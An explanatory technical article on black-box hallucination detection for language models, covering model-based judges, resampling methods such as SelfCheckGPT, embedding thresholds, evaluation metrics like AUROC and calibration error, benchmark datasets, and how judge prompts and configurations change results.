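# Black-box hallucination detectors: model judges, answer stability and cosine thresholds, and the calibration each needs

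## What a black-box detector sees and what it returns

Large language models tend to write fluently whether or not the content is right. A hallucination is content in an answer that is false about the world or unsupported by the source text given to the model. A hallucination detector estimates whether an answer contains any. A black-box detector does this from text alone: the question, the answer, a source document if there is one, and any further outputs the model returns on later calls. It has no access to the model's probabilities or internal states.

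### False about the world, or missing from the source

*Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), gives a short example of each failure. In the first, a user asks for the capital of Saudi Arabia and the model answers Jeddah. This is a factuality error because the capital is Riyadh. In the second, the model has a passage about how plastic pollution harms marine life and disrupts ocean ecosystems. The user asks what harm plastic pollution does, and the model answers that it disrupts recycling efforts in cities. That may be true, but it is a faithfulness error because the passage contains nothing about recycling.

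An answer can contain either error without the other. Alansari and Luqman also describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a date that may well be right but does not appear in the reference text. A model that accurately summarises an outdated report will repeat the report's mistakes while remaining faithful to it.

A detector that is given a source text has all the evidence in its input and compares two texts. Without a source, it must get evidence from a search engine, a second model's memory, or an indirect sign such as the first model changing its answer when the user asks again. Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium*, a meta-study of hallucination benchmarks and detectors, that consistency is only an indirect proxy for factual support. A model that has learned a falsehood can repeat it every time,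 which is known as a consistent error.

### Who has only the text

At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. A gray-box detector reads those probabilities, on the theory that a run of unlikely tokens may indicate a guess. A white-box detector reads the model's internals, either hidden states (the long lists of numbers that pass between its layers) or attention maps (which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones). *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors under one protocol, divides them into black-box, gray-box and white-box. Belikova and Rykov classify token-probability methods as white-box and have no gray-box category.

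The restriction to text mainly affects people who use a provider's model instead of running one themselves. Many industrial products depend on closed models behind an API, an interface that passes text to the provider's servers and back. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) note in *Pinocchio* that many such APIs do not return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities). In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) had 27 methods for estimating when a model's click on a screen is wrong. They could run only eight of them on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because OpenAI had withdrawn log-probabilities from its reasoning endpoints, Anthropic had never offered them, Google had disabled them on Gemini 3.x, and no frontier API exposed hidden states.

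In tests for *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, still returned log-probabilities for the first token, while the other closed endpoints rejected the request or returned nothing usable. Newer models can also limit detectors that use only text. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. A detector that compares Astra's replies to a repeated question therefore has to use whatever randomness OpenAI has set. When developers reach Claude through OpenAI's software, the log-probability field is ignored and each request can return only one output, according to Anthropic's documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, so every extra sample by that route needs another call.

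Black-box detectors trail the others only slightly on average, but the gap is wider between the best methods. Li and colleagues score detectors by AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On answers from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, black-box methods averaged 0.661, gray-box methods 0.665 and white-box methods 0.659. On Qwen3-8B, the black-box average was lower, at 0.606, compared with 0.646 for gray-box and 0.650 for white-box methods. The best white-box method on the Llama model reached 0.755, and the best black-box method reached 0.693. The black-box averages cover only self-reported confidence and agreement between samples. Li and colleagues did not test a second model as grader, which is one of the main options for someone who has only the text.

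### From text to flag

Most black-box detectors take text as input and return a score that is higher when a hallucination is more likely. The operator sets a threshold *t*, and the system flags every answer with a score *s* ≥ *t*. A product may then withhold the flagged answer or send it to a human reviewer.

The designs differ in how they produce the score:

- A judge is a second language model, prompted to grade the answer, with or without the source text.
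- A stability check questions the same model again, either in the same words (resampling) or after a controlled change to the question or answer (perturbation), and derives the score from how the replies agree or differ.
- A cosine threshold relies on embeddings, vectors built so that texts of similar meaning lie close together: the detector measures the cosine of the angle between the answer's vector and the source's, and flags the answer if the similarity is too low.

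Pinocchio, by Hayes and colleagues, is a separate model trained on responses from seven language models. It needs one pass over the text to estimate whether a response is correct.

For a long answer, a detector may score each sentence, or split the answer into separate claims and score those. A rule must then combine the scores into a verdict on the whole answer. An answer with one false sentence in twenty scores badly if the rule takes the maximum and well if it takes the mean.

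### Counting the errors in 100 answers

Suppose a detector has scored 100 answers, and people have checked them all and found hallucinations in 20. To keep the arithmetic simple, the detector gives only four different scores. The last three columns show what happens if the operator sets the threshold at each row's score.

| Score | Hallucinated answers | Correct answers | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
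|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 2 | 40% | 2.5% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 7 | 10 | 75% | 15% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 22 | 95% | 42.5% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 46 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| All | 20 | 80 | | | |

With the threshold at 0.6, the system flags the 27 answers in the top two rows. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags, 15 of 20. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags, 12 of 80. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination, 15 of 27. The base rate is the share of all answers that contain a hallucination, 20 of 100, and does not depend on the detector.

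Precision depends heavily on that base rate. In a product where 40 of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination, the same detector at the same threshold catches 30 of them and raises 144 false alarms among the other 960. Precision drops from 56% to 17%, although recall and the false alarm rate stay the same. Benchmarks can have much higher hallucination rates. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), where the models answer questions about medical images, the rate ranges from 44.1% to 76.5% depending on the model.

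AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this dependence. It is the probability that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random correct one. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer. The hallucinated answer scores higher in 1,394 of them, counting each tie as half, so the AUROC is 0.87. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves, and *HalluScan* (2026), another detection benchmark, gives the equivalent formula as an integral: AUROC = ∫ recall d(false alarm rate).

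The endoscopy benchmark illustrates why researchers prefer AUROC. RadFlag, a black-box method, had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.73 on one model. That seems respectable, but a random ordering would score about 0.765, because 76.5% of that model's answers contained hallucinations. RadFlag's AUROC was 0.37, below the 0.5 expected from a random ordering.

### A good ranking still needs a threshold

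The area under the curve, 0.87, summarizes performance across all the thresholds in the table, but an operator has to choose one. At 0.9 the detector misses most hallucinations, and at 0.3 it flags more than half of everything it checks. Part of the area also comes from false alarm rates that hardly anyone would tolerate.

*SENTRA* (2025), a paper on the related task of telling machine-written text from human text, reports AUROC because that measure needs no threshold. An appendix to the paper describes threshold tuning in practice as "a challenging and critical problem". *HalluScan* also reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which does need a threshold. It first finds the best threshold on a validation split, a set of labelled answers held back for this purpose.

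Improvements at the threshold can barely change AUROC. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), averaging several probability estimates from a trained classifier raised AUROC only from 0.977 to 0.978, because the ranking was already close to its ceiling and the gain lay near the decision boundary. Kumar and colleagues found a different problem when they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro how confident it was in its clicks. The stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.966 on one dataset, but the scores were bunched at 0 and 1, which left little room to trade recall against false alarms by moving the threshold. Gemini also left out the confidence figure on about half of its calls with this style of prompt.

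Nor does a good ranking make the score a probability. Of the ten answers in the table with a score of 0.9, eight contain a hallucination, which is near enough. Of the 17 with a score of 0.6, only seven do, or 41%. Probability calibration means closing such gaps, so that 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 turn out to contain a hallucination. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by score (*HalluScan* uses ten), takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual share of hallucinations, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size:

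ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |share hallucinated in bin *b* − mean score in bin *b*|

Treating each row of the table as a bin gives a calibration error of 0.12. Squaring every score turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.6 into 0.36. The order of the answers doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.87, but the calibration error falls to 0.03 and a threshold of 0.5 flags ten answers instead of 27. Because any transformation that preserves order leaves AUROC unchanged, a published AUROC doesn't help in choosing a threshold.

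### The datasets, and what a score on them measures

A handful of datasets recur throughout the literature.

- WikiBio GPT-3: biographical passages that GPT-3 wrote, in which annotators marked each sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or badly inaccurate.
- HaluEval: largely synthetic hallucinations in question answering, dialogue and summarisation, which a model generated and the dataset's makers filtered.
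- RAGTruth: answers that models wrote from source passages, with annotations down to the word and four labels, for evident or subtle conflict with the source and evident or subtle baseless additions.
- TruthfulQA: questions on which popular misconceptions invite a false answer.
- TriviaQA: trivia questions with short factual answers.
- Natural Questions: real queries to Google's search engine, with answers from Wikipedia.

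The question sets at the end of this list supply reference answers, but the researcher has to generate the model's answers and label them. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the answers as correct, hallucination or abstention, then dropped the abstentions. A second team using a different model and labeller would get different data from the same TriviaQA questions, with a different base rate of hallucinations.

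Belikova and Rykov make this dependence the centre of their meta-study. They write the reported score of a detector *d* on a benchmark *B* as

*S*(*d*; *B*) = the average over *B* of μ(Π(*d*(*x*, *y*, *E*)), ℓ)

where *x* is the input, *y* the answer, *E* the available evidence and ℓ the human or machine label. The function μ is the metric. Π stands for everything that converts the detector's raw output into the form the benchmark requires, including the threshold and the rule for combining sentence scores. The score thus describes a detector and a benchmark together. Scores from two benchmarks are directly comparable only if the kinds of error, the labels, the conversion steps and the metric are similar enough.

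A detector's score can vary widely with the type of question, even when one team holds the protocol fixed. Li and colleagues tested a version of SelfCheckGPT, a resampling method, in which a classifier checks whether fresh samples contradict the answer. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an AUROC of 0.81 for school mathematics problems and 0.53, barely above chance, for questions that require scientific theorems. For benchmarks that require the detector to locate the error within the answer, Belikova and Rykov show that the same prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotation marks characters, words, entities or sentences and on the metric paired with each.

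Synthetic errors may also carry traces of the procedure that made them, and a detector can score well by picking up those traces. *PARALLAX* (2026) proposes a way to check for this in detectors that read a model's internals. For every AUROC above 0.85, it resamples the test set to see whether the figure is stable, shuffles the labels to confirm that the score falls to about 0.5, and compares the detector with a baseline that uses only the surface text. If the baseline does nearly as well, the high score is at least partly due to how the benchmark's sentences were worded.

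## Asking a second model to grade the answer

How well a judge detects hallucinations depends on what its prompt contains besides the answer, how much of the answer it grades at a time, and what kind of verdict it has to return.

### From prompt to score

The judge's prompt contains the question, the answer and an instruction that defines an error. It may also include a source text, a reference answer or examples graded by people. The judge can grade the answer as a whole. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave judges a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a user's request and a long response, and had them return one of two labels. A response counts as accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support.

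Alternatively, a model first splits the answer into claims, short statements that the judge can check one at a time. *HalluScan* uses this design. Its judge marks each claim as supported or unsupported, and the score is the unsupported share:

score = 1 − (supported claims / all claims)

Suppose the source text is a library notice. The library opens at 9 on weekdays, membership is free, and members may borrow ten books for three weeks. A model answers that the library opens at 9 on weekdays, membership is free, and members can borrow ten books for four weeks and renew them online.

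| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The library opens at 9 on weekdays | Supported |
| Membership is free | Supported |
| Members can borrow ten books | Supported |
| A loan lasts four weeks | Unsupported: the notice gives three |
| Members can renew online | Unsupported: the notice does not mention it |

The score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, so the answer passes at a threshold of 0.5. Under the rule that Jacovi and colleagues use, one unsupported claim is enough to fail it. The result also depends on how the answer is split into claims. If the splitter keeps "ten books for four weeks" as a single claim, only two of the four claims have support, so the score rises to 0.5 and the system flags the answer.

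A judge that grades the whole answer at once can return yes or no, which is scored as 1 or 0. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) allows three replies, "Correct", "Incorrect" and "I am not sure", and converts them to confidences of 1, 0 and 0.5. The hallucination score is one minus the confidence. A judge can also return a number. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a brief analysis of the answer and then gave a correctness score between 0.0 and 1.0. Scores from 0 to 100 can be divided by 100 to fit the same scale.

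### Grading against a reference, a source or memory

People use the word "judge" for three tasks. In the first, the judge compares the answer with a reference answer known to be right. Researchers label benchmarks this way, but a live product has no reference answers. The grader in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) sorts answers to factual questions into correct, incorrect, not attempted and unknown. It uses "unknown" when it cannot determine whether the answer matches the reference, and adding this label made an already accurate grader somewhat more accurate.

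In the second task, the judge has a source text and checks the answer for anything the source does not support. This is the usual setup for summaries and for products that retrieve documents before answering. In the third task, the judge has only the question and the answer, so it must rely on what it learned in training.

It is easy to set up one of these tasks while intending another. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, show how this happens with reference answers, which are often just a name or a date. They write down two rules for calling an answer *a* hallucinated, given a reference *R*:

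- Faithfulness: some claim in *a* lacks support in *R*.
- Factual correctness: some claim in *a* contradicts *R*, or is a specific statement that is false.

The two rules give different results when a correct answer adds a true detail. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "Paris, which lies on the Seine", only the first rule classifies the answer as a hallucination.

To measure the effect, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts). Three small open models answered each question, and a person labelled all 900 answers by the factual rule. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the two labellers' agreement was 0.808 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Seven judges then graded the answers twice, once with a prompt based on the faithfulness rule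 and once with one based on the factual rule. The table pools the error counts for five of the judges over all 900 answers.

| Judge | False alarm rate, faithfulness prompt | False alarm rate, factual prompt | Recall, faithfulness prompt | Recall, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 15% | 99% | 88% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 12% | 96% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 89% | 86% |
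| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 19% | 88% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 5% | 73% | 35% |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers from Mistral-7B, one of the three generators. Claude Opus 4.7 applied nearly the same instruction far more loosely and flagged 28. Both are strong models, so the difference comes from how each interprets an ambiguous instruction, and an operator can't predict it from general ability. The factual prompt was also more detailed than the faithfulness prompt, which could have explained the gain. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a detailed faithfulness prompt and a terse factual one for GPT-5-mini. Switching between the faithfulness and factual rules made a detectable difference, but adding detail under either rule did not.

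Judging from memory is harder, at least for the older models that Bouchard and Chauhan tested. They had GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro answer 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, then grade their own and each other's answers. On Gemini's answers to SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the better judge had an AUROC of 0.51, while a score based on resampling reached 0.88. The judges could reply only with a verdict, so they could not write out the arithmetic first. Bouchard and Chauhan expect newer models or other prompts to do better.

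A newer judge also agreed with human raters less on correctness than on support. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy from retrieved passages. GPT-5.4 graded its answers from 0 to 2, with the passages in the prompt. Agreement with the raters was moderate on whether the passages supported the answer (a weighted kappa of 0.40) and slight on whether the answer was correct (0.14). GPT-5.4 also gave higher grades for correctness, averaging 1.44 against the raters' 1.24.

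### How often judges agree with people

Tamber, Bao and colleagues tested judges on four sets of human-labelled summaries (*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, 2025). AggreFact-SOTA contains summaries from older, specialised models. RAGTruth and TofuEval contain summaries from language models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period, and those in TofuEval are of meetings. In FaithBench, ten more recent models each summarised the same 75 articles, which were chosen because existing detectors disagreed most on them.

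The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of correct summaries that the judge passes, so chance is 50%. Each judge read the whole summary. For each prompted model, the table shows results from whichever of two prompts gave the better average. MiniCheck and HHEM are small models trained to detect unsupported text.

| Judge | AggreFact-SOTA | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
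|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 78.4 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 58.3 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.3 | 81.6 | 70.1 | 66.6 | 74.4 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, 7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, 110M | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |

A judge that does well on RAGTruth can be close to guessing on FaithBench. Part of the gap comes from how FaithBench's articles were chosen. The selection used disagreements among detectors, including GPT-4o and HHEM, which probably lowers those two detectors' scores. But o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B were not used in the selection and still scored below 70%. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) later tested o4-mini and reported accuracy, precision, recall and F1 between 70% and 80% on RAGTruth, compared with about 89% on FinanceBench, a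 set of questions about company filings.

A judge can have high accuracy and still miss almost every inaccurate response. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompt templates on 402 long responses, only 13% of which people had labelled inaccurate. With a template adapted from a short-answer benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with the human label 84% of the time but caught fewer than 2% of the inaccurate responses. With a template that returns its verdicts in JSON, accuracy fell to 81%, but recall rose to 68%, with a false alarm rate of 17%. Adding a second check to that template raised recall to 82% and the false alarm rate to 39%. A yes-or-no judge has no visible threshold, but changing its prompt can shift the balance between recall and false alarms much as changing a threshold would.

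Evaluations of newer judges report closer agreement with human labels, mostly on narrower questions. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini matched the majority label of five doctoral students on 99 of 100 short TriviaQA answers. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared judges with two annotators, who labelled different samples of single claims. On the second annotator's 101 claims, Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported ones and GPT-5.2 missed one. GPT-5.2 agreed with this annotator on 94% of claims but with the first on only 82%, and it flagged 12 claims that the first had accepted. It was apparently stricter about overstatement than the first annotator, and another annotator might well have agreed with it. The researchers balanced both samples using Gemini's verdicts, so the figures do not show how many false alarms to expect among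 ordinary claims.

Agreement is lower when the judge has to place an answer on a scale. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 agreed best with human faithfulness ratings, with a weighted kappa of 0.755 on 108 held-out examples, and matched the human rating exactly on 70% of them. The researchers had tuned the prompt on 540 other labelled examples, with DeepSeek as the judge.

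Human disagreement limits what such tests can show. In *FACTUM* (2026), a study of false citations, two assessors agreed at a kappa of 0.71, and a Llama-3.1-70B judge agreed with the human labels at 0.68. A better judge could score only slightly higher on labels like these.

The direction of a judge's errors matters too. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol checked whether an assistant's responses contained particular facts from its records. It never credited a fact that most of the three annotators rejected, but it credited only 67% of those they accepted, typically missing facts that the response had paraphrased. A hallucination detector that made the same error would raise false alarms on accurate paraphrases. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as its judge, with a kappa of 0.715 against legal experts, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them best, at 0.726.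 Gemini was passed over because it wrongly failed items about three times as often as it wrongly passed them, while GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) reviewed studies that use automated judges to label answers as correct or wrong, and found that researchers rarely validate those judges against human judgements.

### Six wordings of one instruction

In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025), Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues varied the judge's instruction and kept the material fixed. The judge was given a source sentence and two paraphrases or translations of it, and was asked to name the one with a hallucination. A rewritten sentence counted as a hallucination if the source did not entail it. If the source is "it is cold and wet", then "it is cold and windy" is a hallucination and "it is cold" is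 not. Annotators had made most of the errors by hand, for example by changing a number, a name or a tense. The test set had 119 items each for English and Swedish paraphrases, and 100 for each of four translation directions (English to and from French and German).

The instructions differed as follows:

1. Find the hallucination, defined as the version that the source does not logically support.
2. The same, after an opening sentence that casts the model as an AI judge specialised in the task.
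3. Find the hallucination, with no definition.
4. Find the version that logically contradicts the source.
5. Find the version that supports the source. The researchers then took the other version as the model's answer.
6. Find the bad paraphrase or translation.

These are the F1 scores of four models on English paraphrases:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
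| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Gogoulou and colleagues conclude that performance is broadly stable across prompts, with exceptions, but the exceptions are large, and only Mixtral-8x7B is steady in this table. Adding the definition alone raised Llama-3-70B's score from 0.69 to 0.84, and the small Llama model's score more than doubled when it had to pick the good version instead of the bad one. On translations from German with German instructions, Llama-3-70B ranged from 0.20 without the definition to 0.87 with the definition and the opening sentence.

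Some of these results have little to do with detecting hallucinations. The models had five tokens to reply, and a reply without a usable label counted as wrong. The Mixtral models tended to answer that both versions were hallucinations, or that neither was. The opening sentence that helped Llama-3-70B lowered the score of GPT-SW3-20B-Instruct, a Nordic model, from 0.45 to 0.07 because it made most of that model's replies invalid.

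An NLI model, which only estimates whether one sentence entails another, cannot fail in that way. It scored 0.90 on English paraphrases and 0.92 on Swedish ones, where no language model beat it with any prompt. In translation, one of the two strongest language models beat the NLI model in every direction except French to English. All these scores come from choosing between two versions, one of them known to be good. A detector in use has only one answer to judge, so the ranking of the prompts may not carry over.

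### Known faults, and what the remedies achieve

If the judge learned the same falsehood as the model that wrote the answer, it will pass the error. There is little evidence that the standard remedy, a judge from a different model family, works better. Bouchard and Chauhan found that on Gemini's answers, Gemini's own verdicts gave the higher F1 on three benchmarks and a second model's verdicts did on the other three. Counts from Valjakka and colleagues show no clear pattern either. With the factual prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 63% of the hallucinations in its own answers, 76% of those in Mistral's and 51% of those in Gemma's. Those judges had a reference answer, though, which should fill most gaps in their knowledge. Models from different families may also have learned the same popular misconception from similar web pages. Giving the judge a source text is a more direct remedy, because it puts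 the missing fact in the prompt.

A judge may also favour text from its own model. Jacovi and colleagues cite earlier research that found this bias, and for this reason they average the scores from Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is easy to mistake general leniency for this bias. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another's responses to the same 511 tasks:

| Responses written by | Flagged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Flagged by o3-mini | Flagged by Llama 4 Maverick |
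|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31 | 52 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 29 | 64 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72 | 105 | 110 |

Gemini flagged fewer of every model's responses than the other judges did, including its own, so its low count for itself doesn't indicate favouritism. It also ranked o3-mini slightly ahead of itself. None of the three judges ranked its own model higher than the other two judges ranked it. However, the measured hallucination rate of Gemini's responses ranged from 6% to 14% depending on the judge, so anyone reporting such a rate has to correct it for the judge's errors.

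*Legal Research Bench* reports that judges were not lenient toward models from their own provider, citing as evidence that each judge agreed least with the experts on those models. Low agreement doesn't rule out leniency, though, since a judge that graded those models too generously would also disagree with the experts. Settling the question requires knowing whether the judges scored the models higher or lower than the experts did.

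Longer answers give a judge more material to object to. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the elaborations from a set of answers and had the judge grade them again with the faithfulness prompt, the false alarm rate dropped from 52.9% to 23.2%. Extra length counted against these answers, whereas judges are better known for rewarding it when they compare quality. Fluency is harder to isolate, because a rewrite that improves the style may alter the claims. *HalluScan* tries to limit the effects of length and order by shuffling the claims and using a rubric with explicit criteria for each rating. Adding instructions does not always help, since a third, longer prompt that Valjakka and colleagues built on the factual one was no better overall.

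Human-annotated examples helped more. Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, a judge whose prompt includes other summaries of the same article with their errors marked and classified. On FaithBench, o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% with nine such examples, while the best result without them was 68.8%. It caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 clean ones. Adding examples mostly raised recall and slightly increased false alarms. However, people must first annotate several responses to the same source, which is feasible for a fixed leaderboard, but a live system constantly receives new documents.

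The same judge can return different verdicts on the same answer. In *FACTUM*, though, the Llama judge's labels varied by less than 1.5% when the temperature changed. That judge only had to decide whether a passage attests a statement, and open-ended grades may be less stable. *The FACTS Leaderboard* samples three grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro for each answer and averages them.

The operator can place a threshold only between scores that actually occur, so a coarse score leaves few options. Bouchard and Chauhan's judge has three possible scores, and a yes-or-no judge has two. Averaging repeated verdicts can refine the score, but it adds little if the judge keeps giving the same verdict. A numerical scale offers more values, but models may use only its ends, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when Kumar and colleagues asked it for its confidence. Splitting the answer into claims gives finer steps, each tied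 to claims in the text. With five claims, there are six possible scores.

Some judges are more accurate on separate claims, and others on whole summaries. In the tests by Tamber and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 67.8% balanced accuracy on separate claims and at most 58.6% on whole summaries, while GPT-4o scored 73.0% on claims and 77.4% on whole summaries. The two settings used different prompts, so splitting may not be the only cause of these differences. A plausible explanation is that a small model benefits from a shorter question, while a large one can handle the whole text and loses some context when a claim stands alone.

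A panel of judges can also give graded scores, since three yes-or-no verdicts produce four possible totals. Its gains in accuracy are small and uneven. Tamber and colleagues compared o3-mini alone with a majority vote of o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, each given annotated examples. With the vote, balanced accuracy rose from 84.9% to 88.0% on RAGTruth summaries and from 77.6% to 79.1% on the full FaithBench set, but fell from 85.4% to 83.8% on RAGTruth's question answering. In another test, a vote that added three weaker judges to o3-mini scored 80.2%, compared with 84.0% for o3-mini alone. *The FACTS Leaderboard* compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with a panel that also included o3 and Grok 4, and kept the single judge because the ranking of the tested models stayed the same.

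Small fine-tuned judges are somewhat less accurate than larger models. MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, averaged about four percentage points below GPT-4o on whole summaries. HHEM, with only 110 million, was much weaker on whole summaries, but its FaithBench score rose from 52.6% to 66.7% when it graded claims separately, higher than GPT-4o's score there without annotated examples in its prompt. Vectara, where several of Tamber's co-authors work, trained HHEM partly on RAGTruth's training data, so its RAGTruth score is a poor guide to how it would do on unfamiliar text.

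### The settings a user has to fix

A judge's accuracy belongs to a particular configuration, and changing one part can undo the testing of the rest.

- **Model and version.** The record should include the exact identifier and the reasoning setting, since a provider's update can shift the verdicts. The choice also interacts with the prompt. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), where judges predicted which of two answers people preferred, the same judge came first under all three prompts in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion.
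- **Prompt and reply handling.** The prompt needs a definition of an error that covers true but unsupported additions. The software around it needs a rule for unusable replies. Judges in *PRIMEAPE* followed the required format exactly 76.9% of the time, but a more tolerant reading recovered a valid verdict from 90.5% of replies. Refusals need a rule as well: in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, safety filters led Gemini 3 Pro Preview to skip nearly 30% of the questions. Sampling settings belong in the record too. The main runs in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) set no temperature, and the researchers did not record the providers' defaults, so nobody can repeat those runs exactly.
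- **Scale.** A yes-or-no verdict is enough if the system will only ever block or pass an answer. An operator who wants to adjust recall later needs a score with more values, and should look at which values the judge really returns.
- **Claim splitting.** The splitter is a second model with its own version and prompt. Tamber and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to split the summaries, whichever judge then graded the claims.
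- **Aggregation rule.** The share of unsupported claims suits a comparison of overall quality. If one wrong dose or date makes the whole answer unsafe, any unsupported claim should be enough to flag it.
- **Threshold.** This comes last, because every other choice on the list changes the scores to which it applies. The library answer scored 0.4 or 0.5 depending only on how a model had divided one sentence.

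## Asking the same question again and comparing the answers

Resampling means asking the original model the same question several more times and comparing its replies, rather than asking a second model for a grade. The replies should mostly agree on a fact the model has learned well and differ on a detail it has invented.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explain this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training data mentioned the name many times gives "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many continuations because the name doesn't identify a particular person. Someone who cannot see the probabilities can detect that spread by sampling repeatedly.

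### SelfCheckGPT and the invented biographies

SelfCheckGPT dates from the time of GPT-3, so its results are history, but Li and colleagues still tested a version of it in 2026. The model first writes its answer at temperature 0, then answers the same prompt *N* more times at temperature 1.0. The detector takes the first answer one sentence at a time and compares each sentence with the samples. Manakul and colleagues tried five comparisons:

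- BERTScore finds the sentence in each sample whose word embeddings are most similar. The score is one minus the average similarity.
- Question answering uses one model to write multiple-choice questions about the sentence. Another model answers them from the original text and again from each sample, and the score rises with the share of answers that differ.
- The n-gram variant counts how often words occur across the answer and all the samples. In its best version, the rarest single word in a sentence sets the score.
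- The NLI variant asks a classifier whether each sample contradicts the sentence. It ignores the "neutral" class and computes exp(*z_c*) / (exp(*z_e*) + exp(*z_c*)), where *z_c* and *z_e* are the classifier's raw outputs for contradiction and entailment. The score is the average over the samples.
- The prompt variant asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence. Yes counts as 0, no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is again the average.

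To test the detector, Manakul and colleagues built the WikiBio GPT-3 dataset, whose passages cover 238 subjects, mostly people. Of its 1,908 sentences, 27% were accurate, 33% slightly inaccurate and 40% badly inaccurate. The detector used 20 samples for each passage.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for two tasks. The first is to find every inaccurate sentence, and the second is to find only the badly inaccurate ones, excluding passages that GPT-3 invented entirely. The last column gives the correlation with human scores for whole passages.

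| Method | All inaccurate sentences | Badly inaccurate only | Correlation, whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.730 | 0.297 | |
| Best of GPT-3's own probability measures | 0.875 | 0.389 | 0.58 |
| BERTScore | 0.820 | 0.460 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 0.843 | 0.401 | 0.61 |
| Rarest word | 0.856 | 0.410 | 0.65 |
| NLI | 0.925 | 0.452 | 0.74 |
| Prompt | 0.934 | 0.532 | 0.78 |

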